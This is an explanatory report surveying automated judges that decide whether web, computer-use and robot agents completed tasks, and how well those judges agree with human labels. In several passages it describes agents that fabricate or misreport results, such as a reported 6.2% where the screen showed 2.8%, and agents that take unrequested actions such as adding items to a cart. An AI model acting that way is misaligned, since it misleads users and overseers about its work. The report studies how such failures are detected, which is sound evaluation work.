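
Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. In the face-wash attempt, screenshot 9 gets a 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the Amazon criteria, while screenshot 13 gets a 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, choosing later ones in a tie because they are more likely to show the current state. WebJudge rates each screenshot once for the whole task, so it may keep no evidence for some requirements.

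A model then notes what each chosen screenshot shows about its criterion and checks whether the rubric's assumptions held. Next, it scores the rubric again using the images, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In the face-wash attempt, the agent lost a point in this second pass for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

The two passes are meant to catch claims the agent made up. A model that has the images from the start may fill in the evidence for a claim the agent had no basis for. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In another attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues say that even people are likely to miss an error like this.

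The verifier accepts some claims that lack direct proof, such as an agent's report that a business doesn't offer online booking after the agent has looked through its pages and found no way to book. But it fails an agent that names the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions, because it is common knowledge that the other division exists.

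A rubric written in advance can't list every unrequested action an agent might take, so a separate pass looks for side effects. In one case, a user wanted to compare two shops' shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the cart. Finally, a model gives a separate verdict on the outcome, and another model call sorts any failures into types.

Judging an attempt this way takes a lot of computation. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria required 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots, although many of the calls can run at the same time.

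### Process and outcome

In symbols, the process score is

r_proc = Σ_{i ∈ A} earned_i / Σ_{i ∈ A} max_i

Here A is the set of criteria that apply, and earned_i and max_i are the points earned and available for criterion i. The verifier does not calculate the outcome label from these points.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the cheapest black running shoe in size 10 to the cart of an online shop. In the first attempt, the agent finds the right shoe, but the shop requires a login to use the cart, and the agent reports this. In the second, the agent overlooks a cheaper shoe. In the third, it picks the right shoe but also adds a pair of socks. The points below are invented, but the scoring follows Rosset and colleagues' rules.

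| Criterion | Points available | Login wall | Wrong shoe | Extra socks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for black shoes in size 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Identify the cheapest one | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Put the chosen shoe in the cart | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Side effect: unrequested item | 2, added afterwards | – | – | 0 |
| **Process score** | | 10/10 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| **Outcome** | | failure | failure | failure |

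The user has reason to be unhappy with all three attempts, but the agent did nothing wrong in the first, where it was blocked. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of at least 0.8 as a pass, so that attempt passes on process and fails on outcome. The attempt with the socks gets the same result, but only because the penalty made up for this example is mild.

Login walls, out-of-stock products, closed businesses and tests that block automated visitors count as outside the agent's control, but the agent is responsible for choosing the wrong item, inventing facts or giving up after one failed attempt. An agent gets full credit for reporting a blocked page but should lose points if it stopped too easily. The judge has to decide from the recording which of the two happened, and the answer is not always obvious. If the agent gets around the obstacle and delivers a correct result from another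 source, the outcome is a success.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. In one task, a user asked what it costs to select a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, or to be told if there were no flights. The rubric had 13 points, four of them for the seat price. Direct flights existed, so the price criterion applied. The agent earned one of the four points and scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the criterion would not have counted toward either the points earned or the points possible, and the agent would have scored 9/9.

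The verifier judges the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which requires guesses about users. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people don't mind if an agent rounds $5.95 to $6, but do mind if it buys something they didn't ask for. The outcome also counts as a success if the agent stops at the checkout because nobody has authorised it to pay. This rule is sensible for safety, but the user in the face-wash example asked the agent to buy something and doesn't own it yet.

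### How rubrics go wrong

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa during development to better rubrics. When writing rubrics, the model often invented criteria that the user had not requested. For example, one user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, the same attempt got 5 of 6 and passed.

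A rubric can also penalise one mistake several times. One task asked an agent to find which member of Nsync or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name and report his net worth. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. If the rubric required Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent would lose points for both the name and the money because of one miscount. The verifier therefore judges each criterion by what the agent knew at that step, so the agent lost points only for the name. This is a fair measure of the agent's work, but the user still got the wrong answer, so a judge that scores criteria independently also needs a separate outcome verdict.

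In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. The model tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done, including lenient ones, so the rubric now comes from the task alone.

A rubric can also measure something close to what the user asked for instead of the thing itself. For example, the number of remote job postings doesn't answer a question about how many people work remotely. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI coding agent improve their finished verifier, the agent added a rule against this kind of substitution. By then the prompts were about 1,800 lines long, and the model did not apply some of the rules already in them. The agent got better results by making the model name certain rules and check them before giving a verdict.

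### Judges that look for evidence themselves

All of these judges depend on the recording, which often doesn't show the file or system setting that would reveal whether the task was completed. The judge in *VeriCUA* can investigate after the agent has stopped. When it has access to the machine, which the paper calls the online setting, it can take new screenshots, read files and query application databases. Offline, it has only the recording, but it can search the action log, enlarge part of a frame or go back to an earlier one.

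Before writing its rubric, the judge explores the environment online to identify the relevant applications, folders and database layouts. *VeriCUA* gives the example of a request to save a note. The instruction does not specify where the application keeps its notes, so a model that guesses may look in the wrong place and wrongly conclude that there is no note.

This is the reverse of the Universal Verifier's order, and each order guards against a different mistake. To keep the context from distorting the rubric, the judge may use it to decide where to look but not what to require. Every hard requirement, which the attempt must meet to succeed, has to follow from the instruction. The hard requirements here are that the note exists and contains the requested text, while the folder is only a place to check. Soft requirements cover minor points, and meeting them can't make up for missing a hard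 one. Online, the context describes the machine more than the agent's behaviour, but offline the judge reviews the recorded steps before it writes the rubric, so the bias that Rosset and colleagues found could return.

The judge then chooses its checks one at a time, focusing on requirements it hasn't settled yet. For example, if new text appears on the screen, the judge may next read the file to see whether the agent saved the text. Its tools are read-only, so it can't accidentally complete the task itself.

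Each result is labeled as attested or asserted evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the state, such as a file, a database entry or a screenshot taken after the action. Asserted evidence is a claim by the agent, such as its message that the task is complete. A screenshot from before an action also counts as asserted, because it shows what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can never show on its own that a requirement was met.

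Online, the judge also requires stored data to confirm a requirement; what is only on the screen or in a running program is not enough. Under this rule, the undo history that the detector accepted as evidence in Shi and colleagues' GIMP example would not have been enough, because nothing had been saved to disk.

The last step is a fixed set of rules, which the paper calls the arbiter. For each requirement, it takes the findings and assigns one of three values:

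- **MET** if at least one check of stored data confirms it.
- **UNMET** if two separate checks contradict it.
- **UNKNOWN** in all other cases.

The attempt succeeds if every hard requirement is MET and fails if any is UNMET. If neither applies, the judge abstains. The same findings always lead to the same verdict, so a builder can change the thresholds without repeating the investigation. But the findings come from a model that decides what to check and often how to interpret it, so two runs on the same attempt can differ.

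In one test on an Android phone emulator, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. A judge that used the final screenshot accepted the attempt, as did a script that a model had written for the task. *VeriCUA* rejected it after reading the phone's media database. *VeriCUA* also abstains less when it can read stored data. It reached a verdict on 45% of the phone tasks when it could inspect only the screen, and on 82% when it could also inspect files and databases, with no additional false positives.

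When working offline, the judge has no stored data to consult, so its rules for success are stricter. It goes through the recording up to three times, looking first for support and then for contradictions, and marks a requirement MET only if every completed pass found attested support. If the result is still open, the judge uses an initial verdict instead of abstaining. A model gives this verdict before the investigation, based on the last five frames and the log. The judge fell back on it for 23% of recordings from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on copies of websites, so in those cases the investigation did not change the verdict.

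An online check takes about 100 seconds and uses more than twice as many tokens as generating and running a single script. The judge also had unusually good access to data in these tests. On the phone emulator, it could read every data store that the benchmark's official checker could. On a live shopping site, it would have to rely on the pages, much as the other judges do.

### Training a checklist model instead

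In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) trained a model to guide web agents, partly because they estimate that using GPT-4o to guide an agent's search through the 812 tasks in WebArena would cost about $14,000. Their model scores single actions on the current page rather than whole attempts, so an agent can compare several possible actions before taking one. Choosing among whole attempts would mean carrying them out first, and eight attempts at booking a flight could leave the user with eight tickets.

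Kim and colleagues call this a process reward model, meaning that it scores each step, whereas Rosset and colleagues' rubrics score the whole attempt.

The model first turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. It then takes the checklist, the page and an action, and writes feedback followed by a judgment of each item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". As in RoboJev, the score comes from the probabilities of the words. For a checklist of L items, it is

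r = (1/L) Σ_l [P_l(Yes) + 0.5 · P_l(In Progress)].

An item that is certainly complete adds 1 to the total, and one that is certainly under way adds 0.5. The total is then divided by L, the number of items. On a list of four, an agent that has finished one item and started another would score 1.5/4, or 0.375.

The training data has about 40,000 pairs, each with a good and a bad action on the same page. People wrote the instructions and carried out the tasks on real websites after three hours of training, and ten reviewers checked the results. GPT-4o then wrote the checklists from the instruction and the human's actions. Kim and colleagues kept the items broad, so setting two different filters counts as one subgoal, filtering. This should keep the model from penalising an agent for doing things in a different order.

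Expert recordings contain few mistakes, a problem that builders of robot detectors also face. To collect bad actions, Kim and colleagues had several agents propose five actions for each page and kept those that differed from the human's. But a different action can also be correct. If the human clicked on the search box before typing, an agent that types into it directly does just as well. They used rules to remove such cases where possible, but the data probably still contains some good actions labeled as bad.

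Training minimises the usual penalty for a language model,

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_<t, C, o, a),

where y is the feedback and judgment that the model should write, one token at a time, C is the checklist, o is the page and a is the action. The starting models were small versions of Qwen with 3 or 8 billion parameters. Versions trained without the checklist, or without writing feedback first, did clearly worse.

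The trained model was far better than prompted GPT-4o at ranking the human's action above the alternatives. GPT-4o is an old model, so this doesn't settle whether training still beats prompting. The trained model also scores individual actions, not whole attempts. To use it as a success detector, a builder would have to choose what score on the last step counts as success, and the model would judge from that page and action alone.

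## How often are robot success detectors right, and does that hold on new robots, cameras and tasks?

Chen's RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 held-out attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appears in its training data. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data, its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%.

The 268 test attempts resemble the training data. They come from ArmnetBench, in which seven robot control programs attempted eight tabletop tasks, and some of the training attempts took place in the same physical setup. Chen kept the training and test recording sessions separate, but the training data included other attempts at six of the eight tasks. Chen withheld the other two tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, which account for 80 of the test attempts. RoboJev judged 74 of those 80 correctly, and the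 VLM it was built from judged 73. Training added seven points across all 268 attempts, so nearly all the benefit came from tasks in the training data.

The 459 unfamiliar attempts cover eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera position. One combination supplies 218 of the attempts and the smallest supplies 16, so the 78.2% depends heavily on a single setup.

Part of the drop probably comes from the cutoff. RoboJev classifies an attempt as a success if the predicted probability is above 0.5, but on the unfamiliar robots these probabilities were often lower than the actual success rates, so some real successes were rejected. The AUROC, which needs no cutoff, was still 0.890. Chen suggests choosing the cutoff with labelled attempts from the new setting, but did not measure how much accuracy this would recover.

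RoboJev also depends on frames from earlier in the attempt. With only the final frame from each camera, its AUROC on the unfamiliar attempts fell to 0.776.

### Changing one thing at a time

Chen's unfamiliar attempts differ from the training data in robot, room, camera and task at once, so the result doesn't show which change hurts performance. Du and colleagues separated some of these changes in 2023. They compared the fine-tuned Flamingo model with detectors that other engineers had built specifically for the same tasks.

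They tested on new behaviour and new tasks in the simulated household, where software agents carry out spoken-style requests such as fetching a book. Human-level accuracy there is about 88%.

| What was new in the test | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| The agents, on familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| The agents and the tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

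Accuracy did not fall with new agents, even though they could solve a task in ways absent from the training data. On new tasks, however, the purpose-built detector did no better than guessing. These tasks differed from the training tasks in more than wording. One asked the agent to arrange four pointy objects in a square, although the training tasks had involved only arcs and triangles, and another asked it to hit a candle with a pillow, although no training task had involved hitting. Flamingo did better, probably because its language model already encoded some information about what a square is, but its 59.3% accuracy was much closer to guessing than to human accuracy.

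Du and colleagues switched from the camera at the front of the basket to the one at the back on the gear tasks. The purpose-built detectors' accuracy fell by 11 to 48 percentage points, depending on the task, including a drop from 99.1% to 50.9% for inserting the large gear. Flamingo's accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points on every task, and it was the better detector on five of the six.

The researchers also put two pegs and a board in the basket as distractions. Flamingo lost at most 4.5 points, while the purpose-built detectors lost between 4 and 27. However, the purpose-built detectors were still better at judging whether the robot had removed a gear, scoring 92% to 94% against Flamingo's 82% to 85%. Flamingo was already weaker at removal before the distractions were added, perhaps because its training data contained five times as many insertions as removals.

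The gear tests' figures for the familiar camera are probably too high, because that test set contained all of the training recordings plus 2,076 new ones. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from testing detectors on recordings they hadn't trained on.

These tests suggest that starting from a VLM helps a lot when the camera moves or the scene is cluttered, but much less when the task is new. On the head-camera videos of everyday activities, where the people, places and tasks all changed, even the fine-tuned Flamingo reached only 62%. Flamingo is an old model, so the exact figures matter less now than the pattern.

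### One model on 23 sets of recordings

*RoboReward* (January 2026) tested a much wider range of robots and models. Its benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and 22 models scored each one from 1 to 5. The examples are grouped by source into 23 subsets. The main measure is mean absolute error, averaged over the subsets, so a subset of 19 examples counts as much as the 1,000 from RoboArena.

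The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters came first, just ahead of GPT-5 mini, and its 4-billion-parameter version came fourth. GPT-5 mini did better than both the larger GPT-5 (error 0.811) and the later GPT-5.2 (0.887), so neither size nor a newer release reliably helped. Four of the 22 models had errors above 1.2, which is roughly the error a model would have if it always answered 3.

The average also hides large differences between subsets for the same model:

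| Model | All subsets | Picking and placing, xArm robot | Setting a table or making coffee, Franka robot | Two arms handling a towel | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.200 | 1.394 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.480 | 0.317 | 1.592 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.510 | 0.283 | 1.366 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 0.370 | 0.283 | 1.789 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 2.070 | 1.002 |

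The model with the best average was almost perfect on one kind of picking and placing, but its error on table setting and coffee making was about four times GPT-5's. Its average would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for a coffee-making robot. All five models did badly on a task in which two arms reach for a towel and unfold it, filmed by a camera mounted on the robot. The lowest error on that task among the 13 highest-ranked models was 1.085.

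Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh, although Google DeepMind trained it on robot data and designed it partly to estimate task progress.

The mean absolute error doesn't directly measure how accurately a model detects success. Scoring a finished task as 4 and scoring a complete failure as 2 are both one-point errors, but only the first changes whether the attempt counts as a success. RoboRewardBench draws on the same collections as the fine-tuned models' training data, so although its task descriptions are new to those models, most of its robots and scenes are not.

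### Fourteen sources and one question

Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench (September 2026) to test success detectors outside the data they were developed on. Its 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) come from 14 public sources, 12 real and two simulated. Detectors judge only whether each attempt succeeded.

The researchers screened about 30 video collections and kept those that showed a robot carrying a task to completion, came with outcome labels, and added a new robot, type of task or type of failure. They used the original collectors' labels, but inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts with wrong or unclear labels.

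The failures have different origins, and the researchers classify them accordingly:

- **Organic failures** happened by themselves while a control program or a person was operating the robot. They make up three quarters of the failures.
- **Planned failures** are deliberate, such as when a person steers the arm into a mistake.
- **Synthetic failures** come from altering a recording or its label afterwards.

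One source doesn't document its labels well enough to classify.

Each of the 13 detectors received the instruction and either the video or 32 frames from it. For two sources that provide only start and end images, the detectors received those instead. Where possible, the researchers used the prompt and settings that each detector's builders recommend. The headline score is the macro average, the mean of the balanced accuracies on the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. It excludes the remaining source, REFLECT, because all 30 of its staged kitchen attempts fail.

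Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77, which means about one in four of its verdicts was wrong. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.75 and slightly beat Gemini when the researchers pooled all attempts instead of averaging by source. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL both scored 0.69, while the 4-billion version scored 0.65 and the 2-billion version 0.53. Two models trained for robot work, but not specifically for detecting failures, scored 0.61 and 0.54.

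The specialists did worse than most of the general models, and fine-tuning seems to be part of the reason. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the model that each specialist started from on the same attempts, with the same prompt and inputs:

| Specialist | Score after fine-tuning | Score of its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
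| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five specialists scored below their starting models. The drop was clear for three of them but too small to mean much for Guardian and FailSense. FailSense and its starting model both performed at chance level.

Fine-tuning can still help on a familiar robot, as it did for RoboJev, but on FailBench, prompting the general model usually worked at least as well.

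### Why a detector scores better on its builder's own test

Guardian shows the effect of familiar data most clearly. On the two FailBench sources that Guardian's builders released themselves, it scored 0.850 and 0.742, while its starting model scored 0.560 and 0.578. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.596, below its starting model's 0.639. The first two results alone would therefore give a misleadingly good picture of the training.

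When a team tests a detector on its own recordings, the robot, cameras, room, type of task and way of producing failures usually stay the same throughout. A high score may therefore mean that the detector has learned how that team produces failures, whether by changing the instructions or altering the recordings.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained FailSense by pairing recordings of successful simulated tasks with the wrong instructions. They reported 90% accuracy on test data made the same way, good results on a different simulated collection with physical errors, and 74% on real recordings after a little extra training. The version that Navasardyan and colleagues tested, which was trained on the simulated data, scored 0.50 on FailBench. Grislain and colleagues didn't claim that FailSense would work on real robots without the extra training, so this score doesn't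 contradict their results. But the 90% doesn't show how accurate FailSense is on an unfamiliar collection.

The mix of successes and failures can also make a detector look better than it is. RoboFAC's builders reported that it was right 80.6% of the time on a test with 960 failures and 244 successes. On the FailBench attempts from the same source, RoboFAC labelled all 30 failures as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. A detector that behaved this way on the original test would have a plain accuracy of

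(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 ≈ 81.1%.

This is almost exactly what its builders reported, but a program that always answered "failure" would get 79.7%. FailBench has equal numbers of successes and failures from this source, so the same behaviour by the detector gives a balanced accuracy of 53%. ViFailback's published test is also unbalanced, with 445 failures and 55 successes.

Testing in simulation can be adequate for choosing among detectors. The 13 detectors ranked almost identically on the real and simulated parts of FailBench, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The simulated part was about 1.3 points easier on average. It draws on only two sources, though, so these results are a weak basis for a general rule.

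### Why movement is easier to judge than contact

The best general detectors' scores also vary greatly between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on the RoboFAC recordings, where a person steered the arm into deliberate mistakes. It scored 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, where people operated a robot arm to assemble and take apart small parts on a standard test board. That was the best score of any detector on REASSEMBLE, where the average was 0.52. In additional runs, Gemma scored 0.61 on the full images and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts, which is still poor.

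Navasardyan and colleagues examined some of the errors and found no clear link to the type of robot, or to whether the task involved picking, pushing or folding. The errors seemed to depend on the evidence needed for the verdict. Detectors usually noticed when the robot had moved the wrong object or one of the wrong colour. They often missed grippers that closed on nothing, grasps that slipped and objects that ended up in the wrong place.

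Much of this comes from how visible a failure is. If a robot should move a cup to a shelf and the cup is still on the table, the difference fills a large area of the image in many frames. But if a peg rests on the edge of a hole instead of inside it, the difference may occupy only a few dozen pixels, which the gripper may hide. The part can also slip between two sampled frames. Images don't record force either, so a gripper touching a part can look the same as one almost touching it.

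Additional camera views help only if the detector combines them correctly. In one attempt, a robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers, while two other cameras showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views but still reported that the gripper was holding the grapes and that the attempt had succeeded.

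*RoboReward* describes a similar error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. A robot was supposed to pull out a drawer, but it never gripped the handle and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. Asked to describe the video, it correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled the box along. In another video the drawer did open. The model again identified the objects correctly, but its description ended just before the pull, and it gave a score of 2.

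These examples support the explanation but don't measure it. Navasardyan and colleagues looked at only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and did not label whether judging each attempt depended on movement or contact. They acknowledge that REASSEMBLE could also be hard because its test board has specialised parts, and a model may not know what a correctly seated part looks like.

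Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested more directly whether models can detect small visual differences. They showed models two frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. ROVER, a prompting method that splits a video into subtasks, reached 72.1%. Earlier methods averaged 73% when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when they were about one to five seconds apart.

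The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM to compare frames. They ran the same control program several times from the same starting position and paired frames from successful runs with frames from failed ones. The model reached 93.6%, and 91.4% on tasks with objects it had not seen. A version trained only on successes reached 88.6%, but did 26 points worse than the full version on pairs that matched a success with a failure. On recordings of real robots, the full version reached 90.0%, against 55.4% for Gemini 3.

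So the images in these tasks often contain enough evidence, and a small model can learn to use it. But choosing the better of two frames is easier than deciding whether one attempt succeeded, and the model had learned how a particular control program fails, which makes it far from a general detector.

### Longer reasoning, voting and cropping

In FailBench, Gemma wrote an average of 1,868 characters of reasoning before a wrong verdict and 1,464 before a right one. Its mistakes therefore don't come from reasoning too little about difficult cases, and letting a model reason for longer may not make its verdicts more accurate. This doesn't show that reasoning causes the errors, since attempts that are harder to judge probably lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes. The measurement also covers only one model.

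Combining detectors looked more promising because they often make different mistakes. For an average pair, both were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one of them got wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of the three strongest detectors, which scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best detector alone, at roughly three times the cost. Voting works if at least two of the three detectors tend to be right, but on assembly tasks all three were close to guessing, and the vote scored only 0.55.

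Changing the image worked better. A model first takes four frames and the instruction, and draws a rectangle around the area that should show whether the task succeeded. Software then crops the video to this rectangle, unless the camera was moving. The detector judges the resulting video with the same prompt and settings as before. The model that draws the rectangle isn't given the correct answer, so its crop can't reveal it.

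With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised the score by about 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Of 2,166 verdicts, it corrected 223 and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015). The score rose most on one of the simulated sources (10.7 points) and on RoboArena (7 points). It fell by 4.5 points on PhAIL, where a real robot moves items between bins. On assembly, it rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

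The researchers also tested whether cropping helps by giving a closer view. With Gemini drawing the rectangles and Gemma judging, the full image scored 0.768 and the cropped image scored 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored nearly the same as cropping, 0.784, and enlarging the cropped area scored 0.774. Cropping seems to help mostly by removing distractions, which would explain why it does little for assembly, where the remaining pixels are still hard to interpret.

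### Newer models and untested robots

FailBench was published in September 2026, but its panel does not include the strongest models of that time. Its best detector is from 2025, and GPT-4o is from 2024. Chen tested several newer models on the attempts used for RoboJev:

| Model | Familiar robot (268 attempts) | Withheld tasks on that robot (80 of the 268) | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots (459) |
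|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 96.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 88.8% | 74.4% |

The newer general models did very well on the SO-101 without any robot training from Chen, and two of them beat RoboJev on the withheld tasks. But none of them passed 80% on the unfamiliar laboratories. They received only four frames from one camera, fewer than RoboJev and its starting model did, so they may be better than the table shows. Chen had also looked at these test sets while developing RoboJev, which may favour RoboJev somewhat.

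Newer models are probably better at judging attempts on the SO-101, but the results don't show by how much, because the models were tested on different samples. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.71 on the 300 ArmnetBench attempts in FailBench, while GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on Chen's 268 attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues took their ArmnetBench attempts only from the control program with the highest success rate, whose failures may be harder to tell from successes. Chen's sample covers seven programs, some of which may fail in more obvious ways.

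The tests also cover a narrow range of robots. Every robot in FailBench is an arm with a simple two-finger gripper at a tabletop. Two arms work together in 98 attempts, but there are no humanoids, mobile robots or multi-fingered hands. The benchmark uses only images and instructions, although four of its sources also recorded forces or sound. These signals might settle some of the contact cases, since a peg that meets resistance can cause a clear change in force even when the picture hardly changes. Navasardyan and colleagues leave this for future work.

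Chen did not test whether rewording the instruction changes a detector's verdict, though he notes that earlier work found such models to be sensitive to wording. Because of these limits, a builder with a new robot still has to check the detector on that robot.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the attempts that are hardest to label. Chen collected 200 videos that hobbyists and laboratories had posted online, and one person tried to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. That person could tell in 135 of the videos. On those, RoboJev was right 93.3% of the time, and the newer general models were right between 92.6% and 94.1% of the time. RoboJev still returns a probability for videos like the other 65, but Chen could not score those answers because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

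## How well do judges of web and computer tasks agree with people?

Agreement between judges and people varies widely on web and computer tasks, even though most of these judges have no extra training and so can't have learned how one team produces its failures. The judge from *WebVoyager* matched human labels on 85% of attempts in its builders' own test and on 48% in a later one. Some of the difference comes from the attempts being judged, and some from the human labels, since people often disagree about whether a web task is done.

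### What a precision of 70% means

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on attempts by four web agents, which used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The attempts cover 351 tasks from five benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, which extends it with tasks that depend on pictures; AssistantBench, which uses the live web; and WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++, which use ServiceNow's business software.

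Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the 1,302 attempts. They looked at the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, opened the website if that wasn't enough, and settled unclear cases by discussion. To check the labels, a second person labelled the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts, which were only about 100 of the 1,302, and the two agreed on 89.3% of them.

Most of the judges received the agent's reasoning and actions together with the last page, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree. NNetNav, from an earlier project, read summaries of what changed on the page at each step. The table shows precision for some of the judges and for the benchmarks' own scripts.

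| Judge | All | AssistantBench | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena | WorkArena++ | Recall, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 77.8% | 63.0% | 70.2% | 94.6% | 63.0% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 68.8% | 87.5% | 61.0% | 69.3% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 81.6% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge, with a described screenshot | 67.7% | 83.3% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 100% | 66.7% | 71.9% |
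| NNetNav | 52.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 77.3% | 43.2% | 82.4% |
| Scripted checks | 83.8% | 25.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 100% | 83.3% | 55.9% |

No judge exceeded 70% precision overall, a ceiling that later papers often cite. Precision counts only the attempts that a judge accepted, although Lù and colleagues describe the result as 30% of trajectories wrongly marked as successful. The share of failures accepted is much smaller. The annotators counted 356 of the 1,302 attempts as successes, or 27%. If the test attempts have the same mix, 1,000 of them include 273 successes, of which the GPT-4o judge accepts 227. At 69.8% precision, it accepts 325 attempts in total, including 98 of the 727 failures, a false positive rate of about 14%.

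Both figures describe the same judge. The 30% is the error rate that matters to anyone who trains an agent on the accepted attempts, and it is large mainly because failures outnumber successes almost three to one. The columns are hard to compare for the same reason, since a judge can get a higher precision on WorkArena just because agents succeed there more often.

The 14% may also make the judge look better than it is. Rosset and colleagues later sorted the attempts by how they ended and found that the agent ran out of allowed steps in 707 of them, 94% of which had failed. An attempt that breaks off halfway is probably easy to reject. Only 283 failures come from attempts that the agent ended itself. If all of the judge's false positives were among these, it would have accepted about 45% of them. The actual figure is probably lower, but these failures matter most to a user who is told that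 the task is complete.

The benchmark's public leaderboard is not good evidence that a model has passed 70% precision. McGill NLP's *AgentRewardBench Leaderboard*, run by the research group behind the benchmark, lists NNetNav with Llama 3.3 at 83.8%, but the paper gives the same judge and model 52.5%. The most likely explanation is that the row is mislabelled. Its figures for all benchmarks together (83.8%), VisualWebArena (85.2%) and WorkArena++ (83.3%) exactly match the paper's figures for the scripted checks. The other three figures differ, so the row may come from another run of the scripts.

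### A judge that rarely accepts a failure

Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench to compare their Universal Verifier with the judges from *WebVoyager* and WebJudge. All of its attempts at web tasks come from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 attempts at tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, after practising on ten attempts with known answers. Two annotators labelled each of the 106 attempts, and a third broke ties.

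The labels cover both process and outcome. These are the results for outcome:

| Judge | Model | Kappa (140) | False positive rate (140) | False negative rate (140) | Kappa (106) | False positive rate (106) | False negative rate (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
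| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier accepted almost no failures, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes. This is partly by choice, because when the researchers let an AI coding agent improve the verifier, they undid any change that raised the false positive rate, even if it improved agreement with people.

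The results on the 140 attempts are probably somewhat optimistic. The verifier's main designer used these attempts to measure agreement while running 32 experiments over three weeks, so the design may have become overfitted to them. The 106 attempts are a better test in this respect, but their labels have a different problem, discussed below.

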